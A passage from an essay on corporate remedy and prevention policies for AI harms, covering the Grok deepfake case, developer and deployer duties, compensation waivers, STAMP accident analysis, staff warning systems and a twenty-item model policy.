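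The harm was foreseeable, because apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that X filed three annual reports on its risks under EU law without assessing Grok in any of them. X's safety team responds that users deliberately got around its safeguards, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI has also sued one of those users, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). The users share the blame, but a company that adds a photo editor to a platform with millions of strangers' photographs should expect some users to misuse it.

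Regulators have been slow to settle the matter. The UK's investigation was still open in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), and Virginia and Oregon sued in November. A good policy would have helped the people in the pictures much sooner:

- X knew whose post each request appeared under, so it could have alerted that account's owner without waiting for a complaint. The person in the photograph might be someone else, such as the owner's child, but the owner could often pass on the message.
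- It could have made a digital fingerprint of each reported image, blocked new copies and shared the fingerprint with other platforms.
- It could have paid for counselling and legal help. People suing xAI describe continuing anxiety because the images have spread, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026).
- It could have let people complain without revealing their names to the public. A judge allowed women suing xAI to stay anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports.

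A company cannot restore a person's privacy once it is lost. When a company cannot repair a kind of harm, it should spend more on preventing that harm and stop the system sooner.

### Choosing a remedy, and appealing against it

Some people need help before the company finishes its investigation. A policy can let a remedy team, separate from the product team, pay urgent costs within a few days, such as a month's rent or a first visit to a therapist. The company can make the payment without admitting fault and deduct it from any later award.

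After that, the team should ask the people affected what they want. Rejected applicants might prefer an interview to money, just as the Rohingya refugees asked Facebook for schools. The supermarket can offer both, but the payment has to reflect that most people who get an interview do not get the job. Suppose one in five does, and losing the job costs an average of €5,000 in wages. About 240 of the 1,200 applicants would have been hired, but nobody can tell which. The company can pay all 1,200 a fifth of the loss, or €1,000 each. The total is €1.2 million, the same as if it had identified the 240 and paid them in full, and nobody has to prove they would have been hired. The company should publish the formula so that people can check it.

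Anyone who disagrees with the company's decision should be able to appeal to someone the company cannot dismiss. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service is a useful model. It is free for consumers, and its final decision binds the bank or insurer only if the consumer accepts it. A consumer who rejects the decision can still go to court. AI companies could jointly fund a similar service, which would be cheaper for small firms and would meet the requirement in Principle 31 for a process that people trust.

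### Dividing the duties between developer and deployer

The supermarket's applicants have never heard of the software's developer, and the supermarket and the developer can each blame the other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to divide the work of responding. It separates four responses to a harm and illustrates them with an imaginary hospital.

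The hospital uses one company's software to turn doctors' speech into notes, and another company's software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update makes the speech software worse at recognizing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The resulting errors in the notes cause the sepsis software to miss some seriously ill patients. The sepsis software's maker loses customers and may not know the speech software exists.

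| Response | Meaning | The hospital, as deployer | The speech company, as developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stop the harm | Switch off the sepsis warnings and check patients by hand | Go back to the previous version |
| Repair | Return people to their earlier state as far as possible | Re-examine and treat the patients it missed | Correct the software and list the faulty notes |
| Reparation | Compensate for what remains | Pay the patients first | Refund the hospital for its share |
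| Prevention | Keep it from happening again | Check a sample of notes after each update | Test each update with many accents and announce it in advance |

The allocation in the last two columns is partly a matter of judgement, especially the rule that the hospital pays first. This rule spares a sick patient from working out which of three companies caused the error. The hospital can then recover the money from the developer, and it can bear the delay better than the patient can.

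Hopkins and colleagues argue that a remedy depends on whether it is possible and whether the companies involved agree to it. A powerful supplier may refuse to admit fault, and a hospital that bought several features in one package may be unable to drop the faulty one. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no evidence from real disputes, but the Spanish football league's argument with its regulator suggests that such disagreements happen. Companies should settle them when they sign the contract. The contract should require the developer to announce updates, keep old versions and share records after an incident, and it should state how the companies will divide the cost.

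### Do company schemes buy silence?

Critics of company-run schemes say that they give desperate people a little money in exchange for their right to sue, and this happened at the Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea. Security guards there raped local women, and the mine's owner, Barrick Gold, set up a compensation scheme in 2012. About 120 women accepted its offers and had to agree not to sue the company. Others held out, found American lawyers and settled separately in 2015. Barrick then paid the earlier group more, so those women had evidently given up their claims for too little.

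The UN Human Rights Office reviewed that scheme in 2013 and advised companies to avoid waivers as far as possible, though it did not rule them out. Companies reply that they need some finality to avoid paying the same person twice, but deducting earlier payments from any later award largely solves that problem. If the supermarket pays an applicant €1,000 and a court later awards her €3,000, it owes another €2,000. The Wells Fargo settlement counted the bank's earlier cheques in much the same way.

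A waiver is easier to defend at the end of a large claim, when both sides want to end the dispute. Even then, the company should pay for a lawyer of the person's choice, allow a few weeks to reconsider and limit the waiver to the harm in question. The waiver should never stop people from talking to regulators or describing what the system did. Some people, like the women in the Grok case, want privacy, but confidentiality should be their choice, not a condition of payment.

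These limits only partly answer the objection. The company still designs the scheme, and a person who needs rent money this week will be tempted by a poor offer, so the appeal has to be independent.

### Finding out why nobody caught the error

Even if the supermarket removes the rule about gaps that the update introduced, another update could bring in a similar rule, such as a lower score for people who live far away. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) for finding causes beyond the most obvious one, which here is the update.

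As Popchanovska and colleagues summarise it, STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Directors constrain managers, managers constrain staff and staff constrain the machine, while information about what is happening passes back up. Accidents happen when a necessary constraint is missing or nobody enforces it, or when the information is missing, wrong or late.

An analyst first describes the loss, in this case that qualified people did not get interviews because they had been ill or raising children. She then states the limit that should have prevented it, for example that no update may lower a group's scores without a job-related reason. Next she draws a diagram of everyone who could have enforced that limit and asks why each person's behaviour made sense at the time.

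| Who | What they could have done | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers | Test how the update affected different groups | Their instructions asked only whether it predicted who would quit |
| The developer's product manager | Warn customers about the new rule | The contract required notice only of price changes |
| Recruiters | Notice good applicants among the rejected | They saw only the top quarter |
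| The recruitment manager | Check the warning in May | She had no access to the rejected applications |
| The board | Ask whether hiring was fair | Its monthly report covered only speed and cost |

She also looks for changes over time. Perhaps recruiters used to read a few rejected applications each week, and stopped when the company cut the number of recruiters. The last step is to give every weakness a corrective action and a person responsible for it. The developer has to announce changes in scoring, recruiters read 50 random rejected applications a month, and the report to the board includes what they found. These checks would catch a bad rule about distance as well as one about employment gaps.

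STAMP suits unforeseen harms because most of the corrections do not require anyone to predict the next fault. It also discourages the search for a single culprit. It takes time and skill, though, and two analysts may draw different diagrams. Most of the research on it shows that it identifies more causes than older methods, but does not show that companies using it have fewer accidents.

### Are some accidents normal?

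In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have so many interacting parts that small failures can combine in ways nobody expects, and each step follows the last so quickly that there is no time to intervene. Popchanovska and colleagues think AI systems in automated workflows fit this description, because a model's output can quickly lead to decisions that are hard to reverse.

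Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts, which can fail in new ways. Cruise's car, for example, dragged the woman during a safety manoeuvre.

Leveson disagrees with this view, arguing that engineers knew how to prevent many of the accidents Perrow regarded as normal. The six cases mostly support her, since staff had a warning in four of them. The break-in at Hugging Face fits Perrow's account better, because several conditions combined in a way that was hard to predict. Even so, OpenAI could have kept the test offline after the first signs of trouble.

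A company can use STAMP to find missing checks, and Perrow's theory gives it a reason to slow systems down. The supermarket could hold every rejection for a week, which would cost little and give staff time to notice a sudden change. An agent could save forms as drafts until a person approved them. A driverless car has to brake immediately, so it needs much more testing. Perrow advised restricting or giving up systems that are both complex and fast and whose failures could be catastrophic.

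### Warnings from staff

Aviation has the best-known system for reporting near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential reports to NASA instead of to the regulator that can punish them. If they report an accidental violation within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty. Flying has become much safer since then, though better aircraft and training also contributed.

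An AI company can copy the main features by sending reports to someone outside the reporter's own department and not punishing honest mistakes. It should not set a target for fewer reports. When Amy Edmondson studied hospital nursing teams in the 1990s, the better-led teams reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses felt safe admitting them. In its blog post, Microsoft advises companies to encourage early warnings because an unnecessary warning does little harm.

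Companies also need to answer warnings quickly. EU law requires larger employers to acknowledge a whistle-blower's report within seven days and respond within three months, which is far too slow when a system is harming people. A company could promise a reply within one working day for anything serious. A manager who rejects a warning should write down why, and the employee should be able to take the warning to a board member. The supermarket's recruiter could then have done so in May. Contracts must not forbid staff from contacting regulators, and the company should discipline any manager who punishes someone for giving a warning.

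### Restarts, pay and money for remedy

A company should test a repair thoroughly before restarting the system. Wells Fargo's first repair failed, and OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after tests resumed. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, a test of 100 conversations would find none about 90% of the time, even if the repair had done nothing. The company would need about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000.

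The person who approves the restart should have seen every team's findings and should not depend on the product's success. Microsoft's monitoring periods are useful because the company must decide in advance what would count as a failure and lead to another stop.

The board should review every critical incident and regularly receive a list of people still waiting for a remedy. For the worst incidents, it should hire an outside investigator who can examine executives' decisions as well as the software's behaviour. Rite Aid's chief executive has to certify each year that the company is following the FTC's order, which makes it harder for the chief executive to claim ignorance.

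Executive pay is a less precise tool. Boards can take back pay, as Wells Fargo's did in 2017 when it recovered $75 million from two former executives after staff opened accounts without customers' permission. But there is little evidence that the threat prevents harm, and a bonus for having few incidents could even encourage executives to hide them. It would be safer to reduce their pay when the company conceals a harm or leaves affected people waiting than to do so whenever an incident occurs.

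A company also needs to set aside money for the remedies it promises. Once it has a sample, it can reserve enough for the upper end of the estimate. At the supermarket that is 1,600 people at €1,000 each, or €1.6 million. Wells Fargo's first reserve proved far too small. For harms nobody has discovered yet, the company has to guess how much it will need, and it can hold the money in a trust or buy insurance. A trust is especially valuable at a start-up because, if it is set up properly, other creditors cannot take the money in a bankruptcy. Character.AI's users might be in a better position if the company had created one while investors were still funding it.

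### When to give up a use

Some systems should not restart. NIST's *Manage*, part of a handbook for its framework, notes that AI may not be the right solution to a business problem. The FTC went further by requiring Rite Aid to abandon any AI surveillance system whose risks it cannot control. From December 2026 the European Union bans AI tools that undress people in photographs, although Vergnolle questions whether a new ban was better than enforcing existing rules.

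A company can set its own conditions for withdrawing a system. It should withdraw a system from a use if the harm is serious and the company cannot detect it, stop it in time or make up for what people lose. Two failed repairs are a strong sign that the company does not understand the problem.

Giving up an AI system is sometimes easier than it looks. If a recruiter needs two minutes for each application, reading the 30,000 that the software rejected would take 1,000 hours, or about seven months of one person's work. Shutting down other systems would deprive people of something valuable. Patients may depend on a medical chatbot where there are no doctors, and lonely users may be distressed if an AI companion disappears overnight. In such cases, the company should limit the system to its safer uses, or close it gradually and help people find an alternative.

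### A model policy

Nobody has tested a complete policy of this kind. Items marked "evidence" rest on at least one documented case or study in which the measure helped or its absence did harm. Items marked "judgement" and all exact deadlines rest mainly on reasoning or professional advice.

**Before an incident**

1. Name a person who can stop each system at any hour, and a deputy. *Chief executive; evidence.*
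2. Have a way to limit each system within an hour and a fallback for its users, and practise both every year. *Head of engineering; judgement.*
3. Keep enough records to find the people a system has harmed. *Data protection officer; evidence.*
4. Put money for remedy where other creditors cannot reach it. *Finance director; evidence.*
5. Agree with suppliers on notice of updates, shared records and who pays first. *Head of purchasing; judgement.*

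**In the first days**

6. Rate the incident by its harm to people, and choose the higher level if unsure. *Person in command; judgement.*
7. Limit the system before looking for the cause. *Person in command; evidence.*
8. Save the faulty version and its records before changing anything. *Head of security; evidence.*
9. Tell people within three days if they can protect themselves, and otherwise within a month. *Head of remedy; evidence for early notice.*

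**Remedy**

10. Estimate the number of affected people from a random sample, then search for each of them, including people who never used the system. *Head of remedy; evidence.*
11. Pay urgent costs at once, without asking for a waiver. *Head of remedy; judgement.*
12. Ask people what they need, and publish how the company calculates payments. *Head of remedy; judgement.*
13. Offer a free appeal whose result binds only the company. *Independent ombudsperson; judgement.*
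14. Never make silence a condition of payment. *Head of legal affairs; evidence.*

**Prevention**

15. Examine every level that could have prevented the harm, from engineers to the board. *Safety officer; judgement.*
16. Accept confidential reports of near misses, and do not punish honest mistakes. *Safety officer; evidence, mostly from aviation and medicine.*
17. Answer serious warnings from staff within one working day, and record the reason for rejecting any. *The manager who receives the warning; evidence that companies ignore warnings, judgement about the cure.*
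18. Restart only after enough tests, with approval from someone who has seen every team's findings. *Safety officer; evidence.*
19. Cut executives' pay for concealment or unpaid remedies, not for the number of incidents. *Board; judgement.*
20. Withdraw the system from a use after two failed repairs, or if the company cannot detect, stop or make good a serious harm. *Board; judgement.*
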